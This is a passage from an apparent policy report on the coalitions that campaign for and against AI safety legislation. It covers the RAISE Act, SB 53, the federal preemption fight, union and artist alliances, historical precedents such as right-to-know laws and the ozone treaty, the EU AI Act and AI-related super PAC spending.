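This pair of bills therefore provides little evidence on whether breadth helps. The second alliance was no more diverse than the first, but it had a weaker bill, a report that the governor had commissioned, and less determined opponents. Li's group acted much like the policy brokers in the second view, and its work also fits the fourth view.

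### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had kept some provisions that California was dropping. Their version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

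New York's governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to replace much of the bill's text with language from SB 53. Trade groups and the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, had called the bill unworkable. More than 150 parents, organised by online child-safety groups, asked her to sign it unchanged.

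She signed in December 2025 after the sponsors accepted her terms. The deal removed the ban on risky releases and the audit requirement, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

The parents extended the campaign's support well beyond AI researchers, but they couldn't protect the clauses that mattered most to safety groups. In both states, broad support got a strong bill through the legislature, and then the governor decided how strong the law would be, which also fits Baumgartner's finding about executives.

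### Ninety-nine to one

The largest AI alliance came together to stop a federal measure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Some members who voted for it, such as Marjorie Taylor Greene, later said they hadn't known the bill contained the ban.

Supporters of the ban chose the budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. Provisions in these bills must affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money. Large technology companies and investors wanted the ban because they disliked following different rules in different states.

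The opponents had little else in common. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep their power to enforce state law, and 17 Republican governors objected to federal interference. Child-safety groups wanted to protect laws on chatbots and sexual images. Unions, safety organisations and populists such as Bannon had their own reasons for joining. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried about children and about her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

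Blackburn and Cruz negotiated a five-year version of the ban with exceptions for such laws. Blackburn's allies complained that the exceptions were too weak, and she withdrew her support within about a day. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The margin exaggerates how many senators the campaign had persuaded. Once the ban was going to lose, its supporters had no reason to defend it publicly, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The campaign needed four Republicans to form a majority with the 47 Democrats and independents who opposed the ban. This was still harder than blocking most bills in the Senate, which usually takes 41 votes.

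Leicht attributes the result to senators' belief that the opposition was genuine. He argues that if safety groups had spent the previous months organising right-wing populists, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the populists' calls as a paid campaign. PauseAI took part, but Bannon's followers were so much more visible that nobody could credit PauseAI with the result.

### Preemption after the vote

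House leaders tried again in late 2025, seeking to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Many of the same governors, attorneys general and advocacy groups objected, and the leaders left it out.

President Trump then acted without Congress by signing an executive order on December 11, 2025. He directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order's force depends mostly on how judges rule and how much states fear losing the money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

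In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass preemption with exceptions for subjects such as child safety, an offer that could separate parents' groups from safety groups. Obernolte and Trahan's draft in June instead offered federal safety duties, but safety groups rejected it. The FRONTIER Act followed with narrower preemption and was still in committee in the autumn. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no preemption law.

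These later fights partly test Leicht's warning. By 2026 safety groups had helped start organisations such as Humans First, and opponents were loudly accusing the safety groups of manufacturing support. The accusations may have hurt the groups' reputations, but Congress still did not pass preemption.

### Blocking and enacting

| Fight | What the mixed alliance wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | To enact it | Passed by the legislature, then vetoed |
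| SB 53, 2025 | To enact it | Law, without audits or limits on release |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | To enact it | Law, without audits or limits on release |
| Ten-year moratorium, July 2025 | To block it | Blocked |
| Preemption in the defence bill, December 2025 | To block it | Blocked |
| Executive order, December 2025 | To block it | Signed, but state laws remain |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Mostly to block it | Replaced by a new bill |

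The alliances did almost as well at enacting bills as at blocking them, but they did much better at blocking when the count is of duties rather than bills. They repeatedly kept federal preemption out of law, but failed to enact any duty above the third rung in California or New York. Illinois went slightly further in 2026, with limited audits.

Part of the reason, as Leicht says, is that opponents of a measure don't need to agree on an alternative. Baumgartner and colleagues found that people defending existing policy almost always formed one side, while those seeking change split into rival sides on 22 of the 98 issues studied. In July 2025 Bannon, the governors and the child-safety groups all wanted the same provision deleted. To write a national AI law together, they would have had to choose between federal and state power and decide whether testing models mattered more than protecting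 children.

Veto points widen the gap because supporters of a bill must win at every stage, while opponents can stop it at any one of them. This helped the opponents of the preemption campaign. In California and New York it helped the companies, which needed to win over only the governor in each state.

Junk's result may explain why the same kind of alliance could win a floor vote and lose an audit clause. Hundreds of groups lobbied over the moratorium, and a mixed coalition should be most persuasive when an issue draws that much attention. Far fewer people follow the final negotiations over who audits a developer, and a company's lawyers may have more influence there than a parents' group. This applies her finding about whole issues to single clauses, which she did not test.

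In Baumgartner's sample, existing policy usually survived no matter who defended it, so most attempts at preemption might have failed against a narrow alliance too. But the administration supported preemption, which makes the defence of state AI laws more impressive. Defenders in that position had only a 29 percent chance of holding on for two years, and by December 2026 the state laws had survived for about one year since Trump's order.

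The alliance's skill at blocking also has a drawback, which Leicht complained about in July 2026. Most of the partners who defeated the moratorium joined to defend state law, so a safety group that wants to give up some of that law in exchange for mandatory testing will have to persuade its own allies first or pass the bill without them.

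## Do artists and trade unions strengthen AI safety law?

Many of the allies a safety group would have to persuade are trade unionists or people who earn their living from creative work. Their organizations have large memberships and public sympathy, but most members want to protect their jobs, pay, or control over their own voices and faces. They might help win votes for safety law, or they might secure separate remedies for these concerns and lose interest in other safety rules.

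### The right to know about chemicals

Labour and safety campaigners stayed together in the American "right to know" campaign on toxic chemicals. In the 1970s workers often couldn't find out what chemicals they were handling, and people who lived beside the factories knew even less. In Bridesburg, a Philadelphia neighbourhood, the cancer death rate was twice the national rate, according to the Public Interest Law Center's *Community Right to Know*. In 1979 the center and PhilaPOSH, a local alliance of union activists and health experts, founded the Delaware Valley Toxics Coalition.

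The coalition soon had more than forty member organisations, including the Sierra Club and neighbourhood councils from working-class districts, according to *Fighting Toxic Ignorance*, a history published in 2025. At a city council hearing in October 1980, a car workers' activist opened a canister of compressed air marked only "X17". Council members scattered and begged to know what they were breathing. The committee then voted for the coalition's bill.

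The ordinance passed in January 1981, after compromise talks with the city and industry. Employers that used any of 450 chemicals had to label the containers and file a safety sheet with local agencies, which had to show it to anyone who asked (Cry Wolf Project's *Philadelphia Worker and Community Right-to-Know Act*). Workers learned what they were handling, and residents learned what nearby plants were using. Unions also gained middle-class allies at a time when factory closures and a recession were weakening them, and environmental groups gained working-class allies. Because the same safety sheet served both workers and residents, the partners had little reason to argue over whose demand came first.

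About 18 states and 30 localities passed right-to-know laws in the following years. Their requirements differed so much that chemical companies demanded a single national standard, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *The COSH Movement and Right to Know* (2011). In November 1983 the Reagan administration, which generally opposed regulation, issued one that overrode as many state and local rules as possible. The standard gave workers labels, data sheets and training, but it gave nothing to people living near the workplaces.

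Unions now had a national remedy of their own and could have left the coalition, but in New Jersey, at least, they stayed. Jeffrey's *HELP in New Jersey* describes labour, environmental and community groups still working together after 1987 on a bill to give workers and residents a say in decisions about industrial hazards.

The neighbours got their federal law after a disaster. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide ran the plant, and the company had a similar one in West Virginia. A year later the House of Representatives voted 212 to 211 for an amendment requiring businesses to publicly report their routine toxic emissions. The League of Conservation Voters' *Superfund* (1985) linked the amendment to the public outcry over Bhopal. With a one-vote margin, the amendment needed every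 group of supporters, though the roll call doesn't show who persuaded whom. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act became law in October 1986.

Its best-known part, the Toxics Release Inventory, made manufacturers publish yearly figures for each plant. Releases of the listed chemicals fell by about 45 percent between 1988 and 1995. Fung and O'Rourke, in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, argue that publicity caused much of this drop by focusing public anger on the worst polluters. They also give reasons to doubt the drop's size and cause: companies estimated their own emissions, the government inspected about 3 percent of them a year, some reductions existed only on paper, and other rules covered many of the same chemicals.

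Later disclosure programmes did less well. *Environmental Information Disclosure* (Beierle, 2003) describes one that required plants to publish worst-case accident scenarios. Industry warned that terrorists could use the scenarios, Congress restricted access, and after the September 2001 attacks the government took the remaining plans off its website. AI developers can make a similar objection to publishing detailed tests of what malicious users could do with their models.

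This precedent supports cross-interest alliances only as a way to win disclosure rules. The national laws made companies disclose dangers but did not let anyone stop a plant from operating. Frontier developers in California already have similar disclosure duties. A campaign for mandatory testing or halt orders would be closer to New Jersey's later attempt to turn a right to know into a right to act.

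### What creative workers have won

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, for 118, and both won terms on AI. Studios may not require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers when material they give them was generated by it. They need an actor's consent to make a digital replica, and generally have to pay for using it. These contracts bind studios, which are customers of AI developers, but don't restrict what the developers build. The strikes would also be hard to repeat against a frontier developer, because developers don't depend on union members the way studios depend on actors to film.

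Legislators have been willing to protect performers whose voices and faces AI can copy. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which passed both chambers unanimously, lets people sue over unauthorised imitations of their voice. They can also sue the maker of an AI tool, but only if the tool's main purpose is to produce such imitations, so the developer of a general model would normally not be liable. The NO FAKES Act, which senators from both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would create a similar national right. OpenAI and YouTube endorsed it along with SAG-AFTRA, which suggests that it would not much restrict how developers build their models.

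Copyright is a bigger threat to developers because it concerns the material they train on. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright and to publish a summary of their training content. Separate clauses require developers of the most powerful models to test for severe risks and report serious incidents. Copyright holders and safety campaigners therefore both gained from the law, but a company can treat the two sets of duties differently. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice but refused to sign the copyright chapter, which it called an over-reach.

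British artists fought the government over AI and copyright while Parliament was debating a data bill. The government favoured letting developers train AI on copyrighted work unless the owner objected. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, led an attempt to make developers disclose which works they had used, with support from Elton John and Paul McCartney. The Lords voted for versions of her amendment several times, but the House of Commons rejected them. On copyright and AI, the resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 only required ministers to publish reports.

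The copyright dispute may have delayed AI safety law in Britain. The government had planned a short bill to make developers submit their most capable models for testing. In June 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had put it off by at least a year so that they could write a larger bill that also dealt with copyright. Ministers had other reasons to wait, including a wish to stay close to the Trump administration, so the copyright dispute doesn't fully explain the delay.

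| Result | What creative workers gained | Restraint on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Strike contracts, 2023 | Consent, pay and limits on studios' use of AI | None |
| ELVIS Act, Tennessee, 2024 | A right to sue over imitated voices | Almost none, since it targets specialised tools |
| Copyright duties in the EU AI Act, 2024 | Copyright policies and summaries of training content | Some disclosure, but no test for danger |
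| Data (Use and Access) Act, UK, 2025 | Government reports | None |
| NO FAKES Act, US, proposed | A national right over digital replicas | Little |

The largest payment came in 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not to test or withdraw a model.

### Performers who stayed

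Some creative workers still supported AI safety law after winning protections of their own. SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047, which was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision in September 2024. On September 17 he signed two other bills the union wanted, one on contracts for digital replicas and one on replicas of dead performers. A week later more than 120 actors, directors and other entertainment figures published a letter urging him to sign SB 1047 as well, arguing that it would protect everyone, not only artists. He vetoed it a few days later.

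New York followed a similar sequence. In December 2025 Governor Hochul signed a law requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers, and another protecting the likenesses of the dead. About a week later she signed a weakened version of the RAISE Act.

The greater risk in these two states was therefore that governors could satisfy performers with a likeness law, rather than that performers would leave the coalition. Such a law lets a politician claim to have acted on AI while placing very little burden on frontier developers. It is impossible to know whether either governor would have been tougher on developers without that option.

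SAG-AFTRA has continued to endorse strict safety measures. It signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* even though the declaration has no clause on copyright, the most obvious financial demand of the union's members. But signing did not require the union to give anything up. A harder test would be a federal bill that protected performers' likenesses but cancelled state safety laws, both of which the White House framework of March 2026 proposed.

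### What unions ask for

The AFL-CIO, whose unions represent nearly 15 million Americans, published its first comprehensive AI agenda in October 2025 (Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025)). ADMIN Magazine's *AFL-CIO Develops Worker-Centric Approach to AI* lists the agenda's eight principles, which include stronger collective bargaining, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection, retraining, and a voice for workers in AI research. Another is transparency and accountability, which could cover frontier developers. None of the headings mentions testing a model before release or a power to halt one.

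Safety groups have nonetheless supported labour's demands. In spring 2026 the AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers, the Service Employees International Union and the western branch of the Writers Guild signed a letter to Congress with ARI and Encode, and the Future of Life Institute signed later. The letter, reproduced in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), asks Congress to put workers' rights at the centre of any AI law and to make federal rules "a floor, not a ceiling" for the states, but it doesn't ask for tests of frontier models.

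The demand for a floor soon conflicted with a federal proposal for audits. Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026 would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have frozen state laws on AI development, which the letter ruled out. An ally of the unions could hardly accept the audits on those terms. But safety groups had their own objections to preemption, so the loss of the audits can't be attributed to labour.

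Unions and safety groups also have separate priorities, and one group can get its bill signed when the other doesn't. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", a union-backed bill that would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Two weeks earlier he had signed SB 53, which safety campaigners supported.

A union can have mixed interests, as Randi Weingarten's teachers' union shows. It signed the letter and the declaration, and Weingarten appeared with Bernie Sanders and the leaders of the AFL-CIO and the car workers' union to warn that AI could displace workers (Shapero, in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*). The union had also accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 for a centre that trains teachers to use AI. A union can consistently want both training and regulation, but the money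 gives this one a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

The clearest case of labour paying for safety politics is the Guardrails Alliance, a political fund started in June 2026 with money from technology workers, unions and parents. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, reports that it began with about $5 million, and it later bought advertisements against candidates of both parties. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reported in October that Guardrails Action had warned politicians to commit to safety regulations or face "active, mobilized opposition". The warning goes further than most union statements because it threatens politicians who refuse. However, Gage places the alliance among the AI Populists, not in the AI Safety faction.

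### What 33 parliaments say about AI and work

If unions could bring their traditional parties with them, a safety coalition would gain a lot of votes. The best evidence on where those parties stand is *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, September 2026), which covers 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026.

A search for words connected with AI and automation in many languages produced 19,411 speeches. A language model then picked out the 5,317 that linked AI to work, about one in every 285 speeches in the collection. For each, it recorded whether the speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what the speaker wanted done. A speech could fall into more than one category. The model had no information about the speaker's party, so it couldn't label a speech by the party's reputation. On a set of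 538 speeches also labeled by a person, the model's labels matched the person's 97.8 percent of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work, and somewhat less often on the proposals.

| Response | Share of all proposals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enable and invest | 55.2% | Support for firms, infrastructure, a national AI strategy |
| Regulate or restrict | 21.8% | Worker consultation, limits on surveillance, moratoria |
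| Train | 20.6% | Retraining, AI lessons in schools |
| Compensate | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income |

Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical right parties mostly described AI as an opportunity and wanted to promote it. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, but on balance they also favoured enabling AI over restricting it. Greens were evenly divided. Only the radical left clearly preferred restriction, and about nine in ten of its speeches with a clear view described AI as a threat to work. Parties in government, which write most laws, were keener on AI than parties in opposition.

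So unions can't count on their historic partners to slow the adoption of AI. The result for radical right parties also discourages hopes for a left-right alliance over jobs, since earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for those parties. Creative workers have drawn more attention. Copyright and the protection of creative industries made up 36.1 percent of the regulation category, or about 8 percent of all proposals, compared with only 13 percent of the category for algorithmic management and human oversight at work.

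The study is weaker evidence about safety law itself. It covers AI at work, and a social democrat who wants AI in hospitals might still vote to make OpenAI test its models. It also analyzes speeches rather than votes, and its data end before the incidents of summer 2026.

### Disclosure, liability and audits

AI campaigners often use the same word for different documents, whereas the right-to-know partners wanted the same data sheet. An author asks developers to disclose the books they trained on, a warehouse worker wants to know how an algorithm sets her shifts, and a safety group wants the results of dangerous-capability tests. A legislature can grant any one of these requests and refuse the others. SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish safety plans but not to list their training data.

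Audits pose the same problem, because a check for bias in hiring software wouldn't reveal whether a model can help design a pathogen. The two kinds of audit might share a regulator and rules on the auditor's independence, but each side would still have to defend its own clause when legislators looked for something to cut.

Liability is a better match. The declaration says that developers and the businesses that use their systems should be legally liable for inadequate safety controls. A single rule could help a singer sue over a cloned voice, a dismissed worker sue over a faulty assessment, and a hospital sue after an AI-assisted attack. In the declaration's poll, 72 percent of likely voters thought AI companies should be legally responsible for harms. The serious objection is that courts usually act after the damage, and no payment could make up for a catastrophe. Liability can still deter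 a company beforehand if it expects to survive the lawsuit and have to pay.

Whistleblower protection may be the closest equivalent to the data sheet. Unions know how employers retaliate, and safety groups need employees to report dangers that outsiders can't see. California and Hollywood's unions could support the same clause without agreeing on anything else.

### Open models, copyright and the pace of adoption

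*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues for treating labour policy as part of AI safety policy. People influence society partly because it needs their labour, the paper argues, so AI that replaces workers could weaken human control even if no system disobeys an order. It also argues that competition leads companies to release models without enough testing, which harms both workers and the public. Even if this is right, it leaves open which bill to pass first, and a law that preserved jobs would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model.

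Artists and trade unions want developers to disclose their training data and pay creators through collective licences. Openness also appeals to people who fear that a few companies will own AI. The case against fully open models is that nobody can recall one after thousands of people have copied it, so a government's halt order would come too late. Performers have reason to share that worry, because anyone can adapt an open model to imitate them. Openness about training data conflicts less with safety, because a company could disclose the data without releasing the model.

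Copyright divides the two camps more sharply. Campaigners for creators can reasonably say that a developer with good records of its training data is easier to inspect for any purpose, including safety. But the threat of lawsuits gives developers a motive to hide those records, and expensive licences would favour the richest companies. A model trained entirely on licensed books could still help someone carry out a cyberattack. Safety groups therefore have more to lose than gain by putting copyright in the same bill as safety testing.

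The dispute over pace is about how AI affects ordinary workers. Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes as an industry trade group, says that technologies that replace workers have often brought progress and that limiting AI would slow wage growth. He would rather improve support for people who lose their jobs. Seth Harris, a labour official under Presidents Obama and Biden, replies that it is reasonable to reduce the risks to workers now, while employers are still deciding how to use AI. Both positions are compatible with strict tests for the few most capable models, so a safety group that joins a general campaign against AI at work exposes itself to Atkinson's objection unnecessarily.

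Anxiety about jobs does not automatically create support for regulation either. Leicht predicted in *AI & Jobs* that Republicans could answer it by promising manual jobs building data centres. Part of the labour movement has accepted that offer. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that the electricians' union and several other construction unions joined OpenAI, SoftBank and the investment firm Blackstone in the American Infrastructure Alliance in September 2026. The alliance hopes to prevent moratoriums on data centres by agreeing on standards with state and local officials. Sanders, by contrast, wants to pause construction nationwide until AI safeguards are in place, which would make electricians' jobs depend on safety law passing. The new alliance gives the companies labour allies of their own, though it does not commit its unions to oppose model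 testing.

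## Can AI companies block regulation, and what happens when they divide?

AI companies had plenty of influence before the construction unions joined them. OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in American politics, counted 648 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 a year earlier. OpenAI increased its lobbying spending from $260,000 to $1.76 million. In Brussels, digital companies spend about €151 million a year on lobbying of all kinds, according to a 2025 count by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence.

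Money hardly predicted which side won in Baumgartner's study of 98 issues, so these sums look less decisive. The companies' knowledge and governments' desire for their investment probably matter more, though both are harder to measure.

### What companies know and where they invest

Legislators who want to regulate a frontier model usually have to ask its developer how it works. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) adds this dependence to Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which "policy entrepreneurs" push a proposal and wait for a problem and favourable politics to come along. The paper argues that the largest technology companies work on problems, proposals and politics at once, and also control the technology. Such a company can release a product that worries officials, explain the problem to them and propose a solution.

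Khanal and colleagues describe ChatGPT's release as a focusing event that gave the largest companies even more power, whereas Baumgartner and Jones would expect a shock to let outsiders in. Their follow-up, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), looks at how these companies work across many policy areas at once. The researchers found that generative AI had drawn companies and governments together, though they had expected more clashes between them, according to NUS, their university in Singapore.

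Their "super policy entrepreneur" is a deliberately simplified model, so it can't show that companies win any particular fight. Actual policies offer suggestive evidence of company influence. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, noted that much of President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 echoed industry lobbyists' talking points and avoided AI safety. Lobbyists may have persuaded the White House, or its officials may have already agreed with them. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser at the time, was a technology investor.

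Companies can also have power without lobbying. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that officials need businesses to invest and hire, so they avoid policies that might discourage businesses from doing so, even when nobody has made a threat. Governments now also depend on technology companies as suppliers. *Infrastructural Capture*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, describes a loop in which the US government relies on a few companies for its computing, and those companies use their leverage to shape the next round of contracts and rules.

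An open threat to leave is often less convincing. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Few companies would give up a market of about 450 million people to avoid testing a model, though they may hold back individual products.

### How the ozone industry came to support a treaty

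People who hope that some AI companies will help pass safety laws often cite the treaty that saved the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed further limits, and in 1980 American producers and users formed an alliance to fight them.

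In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Researchers had not yet proved that CFCs were the cause. But in September 1986 the industry's alliance accepted international limits on growth in CFC production, and DuPont called for worldwide limits on emissions.

DuPont's fear of a purely American law helps explain the change. A lawsuit by an environmental group had forced the US Environmental Protection Agency to set a timetable for deciding on new rules, and members of Congress were proposing their own. National rules would have bound DuPont but not its British and French competitors, while a treaty would bind them all. Most of the resistance now came from European governments with CFC producers to protect.

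The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, froze production of the main CFCs and then required rich countries to halve it by the end of the 1990s. DuPont still refused to give up the chemicals, and early in March 1988 its chief executive told senators that the evidence did not justify doing so. Later that month, after a scientific panel led by NASA reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would phase them out. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000.

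Historians disagree about how much profit motivated DuPont's change of position. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont saw regulation as a way to replace a cheap commodity with patented substitutes that it could sell for more. Edward Parson was much more sceptical in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), because in 1986 nobody had a commercial process for making the main substitutes. DuPont thought it would need about five years to develop one, and customers would not pay several times the old price unless a law made them.

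Producers can also profit from limits on a product even if they have no substitute to sell. Suppose they sell 100 tonnes of a chemical at a profit of $100 a tonne, or $10,000 in all. If a treaty halves production and the shortage raises the profit to $300 a tonne, they earn $15,000 from 50 tonnes. Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to capture such windfalls.

The order of events supports Parson's account. A company that mainly wanted to sell substitutes would be expected to ask for a complete ban in 1986, but DuPont resisted one until the scientific evidence became much stronger. Commercial interests still made the change easier, because CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue and it had a better chance than most competitors of selling substitutes.

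Unlike CFC producers, OpenAI and Anthropic have no safer product to sell in place of their main business, frontier models. The nearest equivalent to a producer with a substitute would be a developer that is better than its rivals at testing and securing models, and so loses less when a law requires both. The threat of a patchwork of rules is a closer parallel. DuPont accepted a treaty partly to avoid a national law that bound it alone, and AI developers might accept federal duties to avoid many different state laws.

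### How the EU AI Act got its rules for powerful models

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 suited the developers of large models. It regulated particular uses of AI, so a bank that used a model to assess loans would have carried most of the duties, while the company that built the model might have had none. OpenAI defended this division in 2022, when it told EU officials that GPT-3, an earlier language model, was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents Time published in 2023.

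National governments agreed in December 2022 that general-purpose AI needed some rules but left the details for later. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, voting 499 to 28 for specific duties on the developers of "foundation models", the large models that others build products on. Academics and consumer groups supported these duties. So did the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, because its members build products on other companies' models and did not want to answer for faults they couldn't inspect. The industry was therefore already divided between companies that sold models and companies that bought them.

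In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy nearly reversed the result by proposing "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral, a French start-up founded that April, and Germany's Aleph Alpha argued that the duties would prevent Europe from competing with the United States. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and held shares in it. This was an example of Lindblom's mechanism, since each government hoped that a young company would bring its country investment and some independence from American technology.

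France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country to block the act. Under EU voting rules, four or more countries can block a law if they have more than 35 percent of the EU's population, and these three have about 47 percent. But blocking the act would also have meant losing its many other provisions, on which negotiators had spent more than two years, and Parliament's representatives refused to drop the requirements for AI models.

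The compromise of December 2023 created two levels of obligations. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test for severe risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. All 27 governments approved the text in February 2024, and Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46.

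Companies had softened the rules without blocking them. Later in February, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of Parliament complained that a campaign for European independence had helped an American company.

### What the EU postponed in 2026

Companies got more of what they wanted after the act passed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the act's main duties for two years. A Commission spokesman ruled out a pause, but in November the Commission proposed one for the rules on high-risk uses, which were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission had practical as well as political reasons to delay. The bodies writing the technical standards were far behind schedule, and the Trump administration had been pressing the EU to relax its digital rules.

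The Commission wanted the duties to start when the standards were ready, subject to final deadlines, but Parliament and national governments preferred fixed dates. Under the 2026 amendments, the rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The amendments also strengthened the act by banning AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent.

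The duties on the most powerful models were the newest and most disputed part of the act, but they survived intact and kept their original timetable. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. One likely reason they survived is that high-risk duties burden thousands of European banks, employers and manufacturers, while those on powerful models burden perhaps a dozen developers, mostly American. Those developers are also divided. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the model rules, and Meta refused.

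Companies have therefore had mixed success in blocking AI regulation in Europe. A few developers, supported by three large governments, could not keep their models out of the law, but a broad group of companies won a delay of 12 to 16 months for the rules that affected them most. The duties closest to strong AI safety regulation are in force, but it is uncertain whether they will last, because the Commission has little experience enforcing them against a developer that resists.

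### Four groups with money to spend

American companies and their employees can also try to influence who gets elected, mainly through super PACs. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with the candidates they support. Many work with nonprofits that don't have to disclose their donors. Four networks of these groups mattered most for AI in the 2026 midterms.

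| Network | Aim | Known funding | General-election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light rules and one federal law that overrides the states | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million each | Lost three competitive races and won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier developers | More than $80 million raised by June, plus $20 million from Anthropic in July | Four Democrats won, four of five Republicans lost |
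| Guardrails Alliance | Make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | AI company employees and two teachers' unions | All five targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Make Democrats the party that opposes the industry | Apparently Democratic donors | All six targets lost |

The records come from Gage, whose guide lists the main races. The Public First total comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Andreessen and Horowitz run a large venture capital firm, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president.

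Anthropic gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the Public First network's nonprofit. Anthropic (2026) says that neither donation may be used to influence an election. This restriction came as a surprise because people had expected the first gift to pay for campaign advertisements, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The restriction has less practical effect than it seems to, because a nonprofit that receives $40 million for public education can spend other donors' money on politics instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to Public First, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

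### The primary that both sides lost

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and groups in favour of AI safety spent about $19 million for him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had promised much the same AI policy and won with 39 percent of the vote. On election night, Lasher said he would not take his cues from Anthropic or OpenAI.

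Both networks had reason to be disappointed. The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost, but the winner, Lasher, also supported AI regulation. Public First could not show that a champion of AI safety would win. It is also hard to tell from the result what the networks' spending achieved, because Lasher was the favourite from the start and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, gave $10 million to support him.

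The main purpose of such spending may be to influence other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wants legislators to know that they will become targets if they regulate without the industry, while Public First wants them to know that it will protect them. If a senator thinks that sponsoring a testing bill would lose her 2 percentage points in the next election, she can ignore the threat if she usually wins by 10 points, but if she usually wins by 1, the threat may stop the bill before anyone spends money.

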